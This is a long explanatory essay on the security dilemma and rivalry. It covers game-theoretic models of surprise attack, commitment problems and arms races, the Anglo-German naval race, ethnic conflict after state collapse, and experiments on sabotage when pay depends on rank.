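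The peaceful still lose everything they have at stake when they meet a liar. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the naval accord of 1935, in which Britain took a chance on Hitler, who signed treaties he did not intend to respect. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. So Fearon may be right that two states could talk their way out of a pure stag hunt, but nothing in the game guarantees that they will. (Signals that are costly to fake can do more, as a later section explains.)

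### The advantage of striking first

Fear of a neighbour's plans is more dangerous when whoever moves first is likely to win. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asks whether rational people could frighten each other into a fight that neither wanted. In a later book chapter of the same name, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either man may fire because he thinks the other will fire in self-defence.

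Schelling found that a small temptation to attack on each side did not grow as each thought about what the other was thinking, though he had expected it to. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally, and both know how big that chance is. If it is 20 per cent on each side, choosing to hold fire is worth 0.64 and choosing to attack is worth 0.4. Both sides can work this out, and each knows that the other can, so neither has anything to fear beyond the original 20 per cent. This holds until one side's chance of a mistake rises above 50 per cent. The other then does better to attack, and both attack at once.

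Schelling's account differs from Baliga and Sjöström's because his actors know the risks, whereas theirs cannot tell how nervous the other side is.

Schelling described how fear can build up gradually between rational opponents through their warning systems. A radar crew can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull, and with the same equipment, reducing one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack tells its crews to act on weaker evidence. This makes a mistaken launch more likely, so the other government has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Both would be safer if both waited for better evidence. But an agreement to wait would be hard to check, because inspectors can see the radar but not the orders crews will follow in an emergency.

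Sometimes an actor gains by striking first even against an opponent who is certain to do nothing. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. They are in a prisoner's dilemma that the prospect of future rounds cannot ease.

Fearon worked out how large the advantage of striking first must be to make peace unstable. Suppose two families share a valley worth 1, a fight does 0.1 of damage to each, and whichever family attacks first wins 70 per cent of the time. Each can then expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, so peace is stable only if each family holds at least 0.6 of the valley, which is impossible. Yet both would prefer half the valley to an open fight at even odds, which is worth only 0.4 to each. If walls reduced the attacker's chance of winning to 55 per cent, a surprise attack would be worth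 0.45 and an equal division would be stable. In general, no peaceful division is stable when the gap between a side's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second exceeds the total damage a fight would do to both sides. With the 70 per cent advantage, the gap is 0.4 and the total damage is 0.2.

Fearon doubted that this extreme case has ever been the whole cause of a war. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but he found none who argued that someone would attack no matter how the diplomatic issues were settled. They had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thought it more likely that a first-strike advantage makes other disputes harder to settle by leaving fewer divisions that both sides would respect. In the valley, a family could accept any share from 0.4 to 0.6 if striking first gave no advantage.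 When attackers win 55 per cent of the time, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55.

### When one side is growing stronger

Two families who know each other's intentions perfectly and would gain nothing from surprise can still fight if the balance of power between them is about to change. Suppose they share a harvest worth 1 this year and 1 next year. The upstream family has a 0.8 chance of winning a fight today, but the downstream family has several sons who will soon be grown, and by next year that chance will fall to 0.1. A fight settles who gets the harvest in every remaining year, and each family loses 0.1 a year by fighting.

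If the upstream family fights now, it can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in each year, or 1.4 in all. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole harvest this year, worth 1. Next year a fight would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to it, so it will have to accept even if its neighbour offers nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 over the two years, less than the 1.4 it expects from fighting now, so the upstream family attacks.

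The fight gives the downstream family (0.2 − 0.1) × 2 = 0.2, so together the families get 1.6 from a total harvest of 2. If the upstream family took 0.8 of the harvest in both years instead, it would have 1.6 and its neighbour 0.4, and both would be better off than after a fight. The downstream family would gladly promise today to accept this split. But next year it could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, compared with 0.2 by keeping its promise. The promise is worthless because both families know the downstream family would break it, which is known as a commitment problem.

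In this calculation, as in Fearon's model, the stronger family dictates terms next year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, made the weaker assumption that the rising side will never accept less than it could get by fighting. The upstream family could then hope for up to 0.2 next year, making peace worth up to 1.2, which is still less than 1.4. A smaller shift in power would be safe. If the upstream family's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, peace would be worth up to 1.4 even with the neighbour dictating terms. Whether peace holds depends on how far power shifts before the next chance to bargain, compared with how much a fight would waste.

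Fearon argued that a declining side may go to war because of the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not fear a future attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, and he attributed the war to the prospect that Iraq could dictate the price of oil. Similarly, German leaders before 1914 feared that a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, even if it never attacked. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon thought this made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he did not think it was the only cause, because they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia.

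Neither family in this example wants to harm the other, but the downstream family wants a bigger share once it can get one. If it cared only about its safety, it would have no reason to break its promise, and an upstream family that knew this would have no reason to attack. The mechanism therefore needs ordinary self-interest as well as insecurity, unless the thing being shared is itself a source of safety, as it often is. In 1939, Finland refused to give up some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and the two countries went to war. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to demand more.

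Powell showed that a first-strike advantage works in the same way as a rising neighbour. A side that negotiates instead of attacking strengthens the other side by giving it the chance to strike first. Giving up a mountain pass also strengthens the side that receives it. In his models, if both sides are patient and war destroys a fraction d of what they are fighting over, the shift in the probability of winning needed to set off a war is d/(1 − d) in all three situations. This shift is larger when war is more destructive, and is 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of the value.

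The upstream family's reason to go to war is also a reason to try anything else that would stop the neighbour's rise, such as sabotage, a blockade or hiring away the neighbour's sons. The rising family has a reason to hide its growth or give some of it away. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack while there was still time.

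Powell also considered a case in which the balance of power is stable but states must pay for deterrence indefinitely. A state may then prefer one war to the continuing expense. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower appears to have weighed a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear force.

### Jervis's four cases

Neighbours do not always arm against each other, so insecurity alone is not enough to make them do it. Jervis explained the variation by whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

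The offence-defence balance affects arms races by changing how many guards each side needs to offset the other's. If one guard behind a wall offsets two outside it, the downstream side answers four new guards upstream with two, the upstream side answers those with one, and the additions soon stop. If it takes two guards to offset one, the downstream side answers the same four with eight, the upstream side answers with sixteen, and the race continues until one side runs out of money. The balance also affects crises, because it determines whether a frightened side does better to attack or to wait behind its walls.

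The second question matters because a family can build a wall without threatening anyone, but armed riders can protect a farm or raid one. Jervis's main example was nuclear missiles. Land-based missiles could destroy the other side's land-based missiles, so each side had to worry about how many the other built. Each side could build as many submarine-based missiles as it liked without making the other's weapons less safe, because those missiles could not easily destroy other submarines. Schelling had similarly reasoned that a weapon that can hurt only people, and cannot damage the enemy's striking force, gives its owner no incentive to strike first.

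Together, the answers give four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states behave like aggressors, arms races are likely, and crises turn into wars. | There is a security dilemma, but a mild one. Peaceful states can often all be safe at once, with moderate forces and slow reactions. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can choose defensive weapons, and an aggressor's weapons give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves and struggle to conquer anyone. |

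Europe before the First World War came closest to the doubly dangerous case. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced leaders that attack would win the next war too. They expected the war to be short, so they kept large forces ready, signed up allies in advance and felt great pressure to mobilise first. Jervis admitted that his theory does not easily explain how the same powers avoided war in several earlier crises.

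Robert Jervis thought that in most periods of history defence has had the advantage, but offensive and defensive postures have looked alike. Fortifications make conquest hard, but the armies that support them can also attack. A government may therefore mistake a frightened neighbour's large army for an aggressor's, and its response can make a mild security dilemma worse.

Jervis had only a hypothetical example of the case in which attack has the advantage but looks different from defence. In it, both sides keep their missiles on submarines and have become good at finding each other's submarines. A peaceful state could show restraint by not hunting the other side's submarines, but it would be tempted to hunt them for its own protection and might not understand why the other side was alarmed. If attack had a big enough advantage, even a peaceful state might strike first.

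Jervis argued that Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century would have been an example of the doubly stable case if leaders had understood their own weapons. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Germany and France could both have made themselves secure without threatening each other. The same weapons could therefore have produced the safest of his cases or the most dangerous, depending on what leaders believed about them.

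Both of Jervis's questions can be hard to answer. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy big enough for that could also threaten other countries' coasts, trade and colonies, so it looked offensive to Germany. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow Germany to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis called this half correct, because the British fleet could threaten German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

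Scholars also dispute the effect of an attacker's advantage. Fearon pointed out that new weapons may make both total victory and total defeat more likely without helping whoever strikes first. States that care most about survival would then find war more frightening and might fight less. This does not contradict the arithmetic of the 70 per cent advantage, but it means that "attack has the advantage" can describe two situations with opposite effects. Rosato does not accept that strong defences relieve the security dilemma.

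Jervis later became more cautious about where the security dilemma applies and argued that it did not cause the Cold War. In *Introduction*, an essay on Jervis's influence, Gavin recalls being stunned by this conclusion and asking Jervis what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not.

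## How can a frightened rival be told from an aggressive one?

Whether the Cold War was a security dilemma depends on what Soviet leaders would have done if they had felt safe. Western governments had to guess while the Soviet Union was arming, and a wrong guess could frighten a rival that only wanted security or encourage one that wanted to expand.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

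Robert Jervis set out both mistakes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, a government threatens a rival, hoping for better behaviour, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The government decides that it was too mild and threatens more. Two sides with only minor differences can end up at war this way. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions, also hoping for better behaviour. The rival believes its own threats produced them, so it makes more threats and bigger demands. When the government finally refuses, the rival doesn't take the warning seriously and goes too far. The MIT course notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) point out that the two models lead to opposite advice. Conciliation is safer with a frightened rival, and firmness is safer with an aggressive one.

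The First World War is the usual example of a spiral, and the Second of failed deterrence. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war" (reprinted in *Arms Races in International Politics*, Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016). According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, the peacemakers of 1919 agreed with him and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations, but the events of the 1930s seemed to prove him wrong.

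Several misperceptions make spirals more likely. The MIT notes describe governments that think circumstances forced them to act harshly and assume the other side knows this, so they mistake its anger for malice or a bluff. Patriotic schoolbooks make this worse by leaving out the harm a country has done to others. Some governments also expect threatened states to give in, though such states more often resist.

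A spiral can also start without any misunderstanding. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes spirals caused by the security dilemma, in which a state deliberately takes measures for its own safety that also threaten others. Better self-knowledge would not stop a government from taking such measures.

### Why the same build-up fits both models

Suppose the upstream family in the valley has just hired four guards. The downstream family can conciliate it by dismissing some of its own guards and offering more of the spring water, or it can stand firm by hiring guards and refusing any concession. Its payoffs might look like this:

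| | Neighbour is frightened | Neighbour is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Conciliate** | 4 | 0 |
| **Stand firm** | 1 | 3 |

Either mistake means a loss of 3, so the family should conciliate if its neighbour is more likely to be frightened than aggressive. Suppose it put the chance that its neighbour was frightened at 60 per cent before the guards arrived. Every aggressive family would have hired guards, but so would nine out of ten frightened ones. Of 100 such neighbours, 54 frightened ones and 40 aggressive ones would have guards. The chance that the neighbour is frightened is now 54 in 94, or 57 per cent, so the family has learned almost nothing from the build-up.

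The family would learn more from something that frightened families seldom do. If nine out of ten aggressive families would buy horses for raiding, but only three out of ten frightened ones would, seeing horses would lower the chance that the neighbour is frightened from 60 to 33 per cent. The family should then stand firm. But where attack has a large advantage, frightened families want horses too, so the family learns much less from seeing them. Jervis called this situation doubly dangerous. Motives are therefore hardest to read when a mistake is likely to do the most harm.

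The neighbour's reaction doesn't reveal its motive either. If it hires more guards after a warning, the warning may have frightened it or may have been too weak to deter it. So a family that misjudged its neighbour from the start can keep finding evidence for its mistaken view.

The MIT notes list some conditions that make concessions riskier. An aggressor that knows it is one will assume that others know too, so it will see any concession as weakness. A strong rival may also see weakness, because it has more reason to think its threats worked. Giving in to an illegitimate demand invites more such demands. Some concessions may also help the rival take more later, as the islands Stalin demanded from Finland might have done if Finland had not refused.

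The hardest rivals to classify are the "neurotic Wilhelmine states" described in the notes, named after the Germany of Kaiser Wilhelm II. These states forget their acts of aggression as soon as they commit them, so they experience resistance as an unprovoked attack. They are aggressors, but conciliation may be safer than firmness, which provokes them as it would a frightened state.

Sometimes the downstream family can avoid relying on one model by building a wall instead of hiring guards. The neighbour may also be able to prove its good intentions with a signal that an aggressor would lose too much by sending.

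### How much does insecurity explain?

In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), the political scientist Randall Schweller objected that it would be odd for states to fear each other if they all wanted only security. He argued that theorists who make this assumption have left out the states that cause the trouble, those that want to expand. If there is an aggressor, its neighbours are right to arm and are simply defending themselves, and if there is none, they have nothing to fear. On this view, real security dilemmas are rare, and most apparent ones are cases of aggressors and their intended victims.

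Schweller's argument works only if states can learn each other's motives before they have to act. In Baliga and Sjöström's model they can't, and everyone may arm even if only one actor in a million is an aggressor. Schweller is right that the fear in that model has to start with a real aggressor. But two actors who arm against each other may both be harmless, so the existence of an aggressor somewhere does not explain what either of them wants.

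In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues that great powers will try to dominate their regions even if none of them starts out aggressive. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every great power can do others some harm, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, that survival is each state's main goal, and that states act rationally. He concludes that a great power is safest when it dominates its own region and no other state dominates another region. If he is right, telling a frightened great power from an aggressive one is of little use to its neighbours, because both will try to dominate them.

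Mearsheimer's conclusion also requires that trying to dominate makes a state safer on average. But other states often combine against the attempt. He counts Napoleonic France, imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan as failures, and only the United States as a success. Uncertainty about a neighbour also doesn't always justify treating it as an enemy. A family that is 95 per cent sure its neighbour is peaceful has much less reason to risk a fight than one that is 50 per cent sure.

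Charles Glaser started from similar assumptions but was more hopeful. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), he argued that competition is risky too, because a state may lose the arms race or make its rival less secure and therefore more dangerous. So even a selfish state has a reason to care about its rival's security. Whether it should arm or hold back depends on its power, the offence-defence balance, and what it knows about the rival's motives. But in later work, Glaser concluded that a state that wants only security may be right to race if attack has the advantage, if its rival is rising, or if a new technology has wiped out its lead.

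To follow this advice, a government has to judge the offence-defence balance before a war tests it. European governments misjudged it badly before 1914, and Mearsheimer has questioned whether anyone can reliably recognise an offensive advantage. Glaser's theory is therefore more useful for judging what a well-informed government should do than for predicting how governments will actually behave.

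Alexander Wendt disagreed with all three about where motives come from. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), he argued that states learn what they want, and whom to fear, from how they treat each other. Two actors who have never met have no reason to assume the worst. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and over many exchanges they become friends, rivals or enemies. Wendt observed that American military power means something different to Canada than to Cuba, though both are much weaker neighbours. States can become enemies without a higher authority over them, but they don't have to. In the dyke example, how a family treats its neighbour can change the neighbour's k.

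Wendt accepted that a single predatory state can force the others into power politics, which concedes a good deal to Schweller. His account is also less convincing when the stakes are high. A family that one misread gesture could destroy can't risk many exchanges, and a friendly past doesn't guarantee that the neighbour's heirs will be friendly. But his argument shows a risk of caution that the payoff table leaves out. Standing firm against a frightened neighbour may not only lose the chance of a better deal but also turn the neighbour into an enemy.

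### Do arms races lead to war?

If spirals are common, disputes that follow an arms race should become wars more often than other disputes. Wallace (1979) tested this in *Arms Races and Escalation* using 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates, so that a high score would indicate rapid growth on both sides. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

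Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate Wallace's result for disputes from 1816 to 1970, but changed how arms races were measured and disputes were coded. He found no clear relationship between arms races and escalation. Wallace had multiplied the two states' growth rates, which can give a high score to a largely one-sided build-up, since rates of 20 and 5 per cent give the same product as two rates of 10 per cent. Wallace had also counted each pair of states separately, so a single war between two alliances of three could count as nine. Much of the support for Wallace's result came from the world wars, including pairs of states that joined a war already under way.

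In Diehl's recount, only 25 per cent of disputes preceded by a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars had no such build-up before them. The second figure is weaker evidence against Wallace than it seems, because most disputes had no arms race before them, so most wars would lack one even if arms races were dangerous. It is more useful to compare how often disputes became wars with and without an arms race. One version of Diehl's recount still shows a higher rate after an arms race, but with only 13 such disputes, the difference could easily be chance.

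Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, combined the competing measures of arms races with the competing lists of disputes. The relationship was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. One of these tests used Diehl's measure and a larger set of disputes:

| | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
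|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl, one version** | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample, one test** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

In Wallace's count, war was about nineteen times as likely after an arms race as without one. In Sample's, it was about three times as likely, but nearly three quarters of the disputes that followed arms races did not become wars. Most wars also seem to start without an arms race. In *Arms and Insecurity* (1960), Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of the mathematical study of war, reported that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

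All these counts start with disputes, so they miss any dispute that an arms build-up prevented. If arming usually kept the peace, the disputes that did occur might be the few hard cases where it failed. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, addressed this by identifying arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars, which is evidence against the idea that arms races generally deter conflict.

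The association between arms races and war is weaker evidence for the spiral model, because an aggressor that arms before attacking and a victim that arms because it sees the attack coming would produce the same statistics as two frightened states. Hostility could also cause both the arming and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues still found the association after controlling statistically for existing hostility, but spending figures alone can't show why a government armed.

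### The Anglo-German naval race

The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 began with a German plan to gain influence over Britain. In June 1897, Admiral Alfred Tirpitz, the incoming head of Germany's Imperial Navy Office, wrote that England was Germany's most dangerous naval enemy and that Germany needed a fleet against it as a "political power factor". According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), the Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900 aimed at two large German warships for every three British ones. This would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and so a way to make Britain accept it as an equal world power. According to another 1914-1918-online article, Tirpitz also hoped the fleet would make Germany an attractive ally. Britain instead reached agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907.

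British naval planners noticed the German programme early, but until well after 1906 they worried more about France and Russia. The first German build-up is therefore hard to describe as a reply to British ships aimed at Germany.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was bigger, faster and more heavily armed than any earlier battleship. Germany began building large ships of the new type, three a year under its 1906 bill and four a year under its 1908 bill. By 1909 many people in Britain suspected Germany of secretly building faster than it had announced, and the British government ordered a massive programme of its own. Germans meanwhile feared a surprise British attack. Arthur Lee, a civilian member of the board that ran the Royal Navy, had said publicly that in a war Britain "would get its blow in first". Historians call this fear the "Copenhagen complex", after the British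 attack on the Danish capital in 1807.

German naval commanders had good reason to feel vulnerable. Most of their sailors were conscripts who served three years, and new recruits replaced many of them every October. The commanders complained that the fleet was ready for war for only four months a year. Matthew Seligmann's chapter on the naval race, in the volume by Mahnken and colleagues, describes how Germany tried to fix this in 1912, after a crisis over Morocco had brought it close to war with Britain. The new plan added 15,000 officers and men and raised the number of battleships in the active fleet from 17 to 25.

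Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, had been preparing to cut naval spending, but he dropped the cuts and warned the Cabinet that about four-fifths of the German navy would now be permanently on a war footing. German commanders had wanted this measure because they felt exposed, but it threatened what Seligmann considers Britain's greatest advantage, its superior readiness for war. Germany couldn't find enough trained men, however, and Britain kept its lead. Better information about German strength then slowed the competition. When Churchill learned that Germany would have three fewer ships in full commission than he had expected, he scaled back the planned British increase to match.

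Fear was only part of Britain's motive. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head from 1904, wanted each new class of battleship to be better than the last, because British shipyards could replace outdated ships faster than anyone else's. Bigger ships also forced Germany to dredge its shallow harbours. When Tirpitz asked through a private channel in 1908 whether Britain would limit the size of ships and guns, Fisher refused outright. Tirpitz also blocked compromises that German chancellors wanted. Britain's war minister, Richard Haldane, held talks in Berlin in February 1912, but they failed because neither government would accept an agreement that put it at a disadvantage.

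Germany could not afford to keep up with Britain. Its naval budget rose by 105 per cent between 1905 and 1914, while Britain's rose by 32 per cent between 1904–5 and 1913–14. When war came, Britain had 45 dreadnought-type ships in service or under construction, and Germany had 26, four fewer than Tirpitz's ratio required.

Historians disagree about why Germany built the fleet. Some emphasise the Kaiser's wish to rival the Royal Navy, and others Tirpitz's ambitions for his department. Others argue that conservative elites wanted a patriotic cause to protect their position at home. Seligmann thinks all of these played a part but the desire for influence abroad mattered most. If so, Germany does not fit the definition of a neutral actor, because a guarantee against British attack would not have given it equality as a world power. Historians also disagree about how much the race mattered to Britain.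 Many scholars of the Royal Navy now play it down, while scholars of German policy still stress how serious the challenge was.

1914-1918-online concludes that the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, since Britain had clearly won it years before. But losing the race added to German elites' panic about their country's future as a world power, and the article treats that panic as a necessary condition for Germany's brinkmanship in July 1914. On that reading, British firmness defeated Tirpitz's plan, as the deterrence model would predict, but also made German leaders more willing to risk a war.

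## How do people, groups and firms behave when rank decides who is secure?

Historians of the naval race have to infer motives from letters and budgets, and those motives were mixed. Employees, ethnic groups and schoolboys also become rivals, and researchers can sometimes change the rules of their contests to see how their behavior changes. For example, an experimenter can let one player attack a partner who cannot attack back, which removes fear as a motive but leaves greed and malice.

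### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He compared the contest for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. A growing economy can produce more bread for everyone, but it cannot put more people in the top tenth of earners. Suppose 100 people apply for ten secure jobs, and the employer hires the ten with the most schooling. If all of them study for another year, there are still ten jobs and the same people get them. The applicants have studied for a hundred more years between them without changing their order, though some of the study may make them better at the work. Anyone who skips the year while the others study drops to the bottom of the list, so nobody can safely skip it alone.

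The economist Robert Frank showed in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) and later books how a contest for rank can lead people to give up safety. A parent can take a more dangerous job for higher pay to outbid other families for a house near a better school. If every parent does this, house prices rise, half the children still go to schools in the bottom half, and all the parents face more danger at work. Frank thought this helped to explain why workers support safety rules that each might ignore if left to choose. He took a similar example from Schelling, who had noticed that ice hockey players skated without helmets when they were free to choose but favoured a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

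Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 and others $25,000, and in the other they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the smaller income. If people value their own income minus k times everyone else's, choosing the smaller income implies a k above about 0.29. People were much less concerned with rank when asked about holidays. The choices were hypothetical, and they don't show whether people wanted rank for pride or for protection.

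### Self-fulfilling fears

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described false beliefs that come true because people act on them. His best-known example is a run on a healthy bank. Say 100 depositors have $100 each in a bank that could raise only $6,000 if it had to sell its loans today. As long as nobody worries, everyone's money is safe. If a false rumour sends them all to the counter, the first 60 get their $100 back and the last 40 get nothing. Safety now depends on a depositor's place in the queue. Even someone who knows the rumour is false has to run if enough others believe it.

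Merton also discussed American trade unions that shut out Black workers in the belief that they were strikebreakers. The exclusion left many Black workers with few job openings except those that strikes created. He noted that Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared from industries whose unions had begun to admit Black workers. This is good evidence against the unions' belief, although other things were changing in those industries too. Merton saw the same process in two nations that think war is inevitable and keep answering each other's "defensive" moves. He thought the process "operates only in the absence of deliberate institutional controls". Deposit insurance is such a control, because depositors who are sure to get their money back have no reason to run.

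When a state collapses, its ethnic groups suddenly lose the institutions that controlled them. In *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, Barry Posen (1993) applied Jervis's reasoning to the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. He argued that attack and defence are hard to tell apart after such a collapse. A new group's main military strength is its infantry, and good infantry depends on solidarity. So when a group revives its flags, songs and national history to defend itself, its neighbours think it is getting ready to fight.

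Posen thought attack often has the advantage as well, because of where people live. Villagers surrounded by another group are easy to drive out and hard to defend, so their kin elsewhere have a reason to move in early. Groups also inherit unequal shares of the old army's weapons. The better-armed group may want to strike before its lead disappears, which is the same commitment problem the family with a rising neighbour faced.

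Serbs made up about 12 per cent of Croatia's population, and many remembered the fascist Croatian state that had murdered huge numbers of Serbs during the Second World War. In 1990 a new nationalist government brought back national symbols and ended the Serbs' constitutional status as a founding nation of Croatia. Many Serbs felt threatened and armed themselves. Faced with armed Serbs backed by Belgrade, many Croats feared losing their land, and a full-scale war began in 1991. Posen contrasted this with the peaceful separation of Russia and Ukraine, which he attributed partly to the nuclear weapons then in Ukraine. Ukraine later gave them up, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. That sequence fits Posen's emphasis on deterrence, but Russian ambition could also explain it.

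Gagnon (1994), in *Ethnic Nationalism and International Conflict*, argued that Serbia's leaders provoked violence to protect their power from reformers. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1999), in *The Rationality of Fear*, combined this explanation with one based on citizens' fear. A leader who is about to lose office gambles on conflict, and citizens who can't tell whether the other group is dangerous support him because misjudging it could get them killed. In this account, most citizens are neutral actors, unlike the leader.

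Ethnic difference alone rarely leads to war. Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, compared the ethnic violence in Africa between 1960 and 1979 with the number of neighbouring groups that could have fought, and found violence in well under 1 per cent of the possible cases. But most of those groups lived under a working state, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens when a state collapses.

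### Sabotage when firms pay by rank

When an employer pays by rank, a worker can win a promotion by doing more or by making a rival do less. A bigger pay gap between ranks makes both more attractive. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argued that smaller differences in pay reduce uncooperative behaviour in such workplaces.

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, set out a simple version of the argument, in which three workers compete for one bonus. Each worker's output is effort, plus or minus up to 60 units of luck, minus the damage done by the other two. Effort of e costs e²/70. Sabotage of s costs more, s²/20, because saboteurs have to hide what they do. An extra unit of either raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120. If Δ is the gap between the winner's and losers' pay, a worker increases effort until the cost of one more unit, 2e/70, equals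 the expected gain, Δ/120. The same reasoning for sabotage gives 2s/20 = Δ/120. So e = 7Δ/24 and s = Δ/12.

With a prize gap of 120, each worker puts in 35 units of effort and 10 of sabotage. Each loses 20 units of output to sabotage by the other two, which leaves 15 on average. Doubling the gap doubles all these figures, so a bigger gap still gives the employer more output, even though sabotage destroys more than half of what the workers produce. This result depends on the cost of sabotage, which here is three and a half times that of the same amount of effort. If sabotage cost less than twice as much as effort, a bigger gap would reduce output.

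Harbring and Irlenbusch tested the model on 336 students, who played in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. One student acted as the employer and chose how to pay the other three. Effort and sabotage both rose with the pay gap. When the employer raised total pay, the workers put in more effort in return but did not cut back on sabotage. Extra effort rewarded the employer and also improved a worker's own chance of winning, whereas less sabotage would have reduced that chance.

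Students sabotaged each other less when the instructions used the words "employer", "employees" and "sabotage" instead of the usual neutral terms. Sabotage also fell when the four participants could exchange messages, because they agreed on equal pay and higher output. The employers chose the pay gaps themselves, so the workers may have been reacting partly to what a large gap suggested about the employer.

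Much real sabotage consists of what people say about each other's work. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students spend half an hour printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and stuffing them. All earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality, and some could also win a $25 bonus for being the most productive of eight people in a room. In some sessions only a supervisor judged the work. In others the students also counted and rated each other's work, and their reports affected who won, so each could gain by under-reporting the rest. A postal worker counted the envelopes independently.

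The bonus alone raised output by about 1.1 envelopes per person, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. When rivals' reports counted, students produced about 2.5 fewer envelopes, which left output lower than with no bonus. They credited each other with about two fewer quality-adjusted envelopes than the postal worker did. Only 60 per cent of them had expected an honest count, compared with 88 per cent of all the students in the experiment.

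Carpenter and colleagues concluded that students worked less because they expected their rivals to cheat them. The comparison between pay schemes is good evidence that the chance of sabotage lowered output. The role of expectations is less certain, because students reported them only after they had finished working. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, some insecure competitors give up rather than fight back.

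Some firms require managers to rank their staff. General Electric's managers had to rate 20 per cent of employees as top performers and 10 per cent as poor ones. In *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration*, Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021) compared such a system with one in which a supervisor could divide bonuses freely. Forced ratings made students sort cards faster when they worked alone and more slowly when they worked in teams of three.

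In another experiment by Loberg and colleagues, each team member had different information that would help the team make a prediction. Under forced ratings, members sent each other fewer useful messages and their predictions were less accurate, but they made as much small talk as before. Sharing less useful information was enough to hurt a colleague's performance, even without sabotage. Loberg and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which forced ratings raised individual productivity but lowered performance when people could sabotage each other.

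Evidence from real workplaces is more limited because people hide sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch discuss a survey of Australian manufacturing workers, who reported less helpfulness in their work groups where promotion incentives were strong. They also discuss a study of football after FIFA made winning more valuable. Teams tended to take more shots at goal and get more yellow cards, but according to Carpenter and colleagues, they scored no more goals than before. The football study is stronger evidence of cause than the survey because it compared the same teams in a competition whose rewards had not changed.

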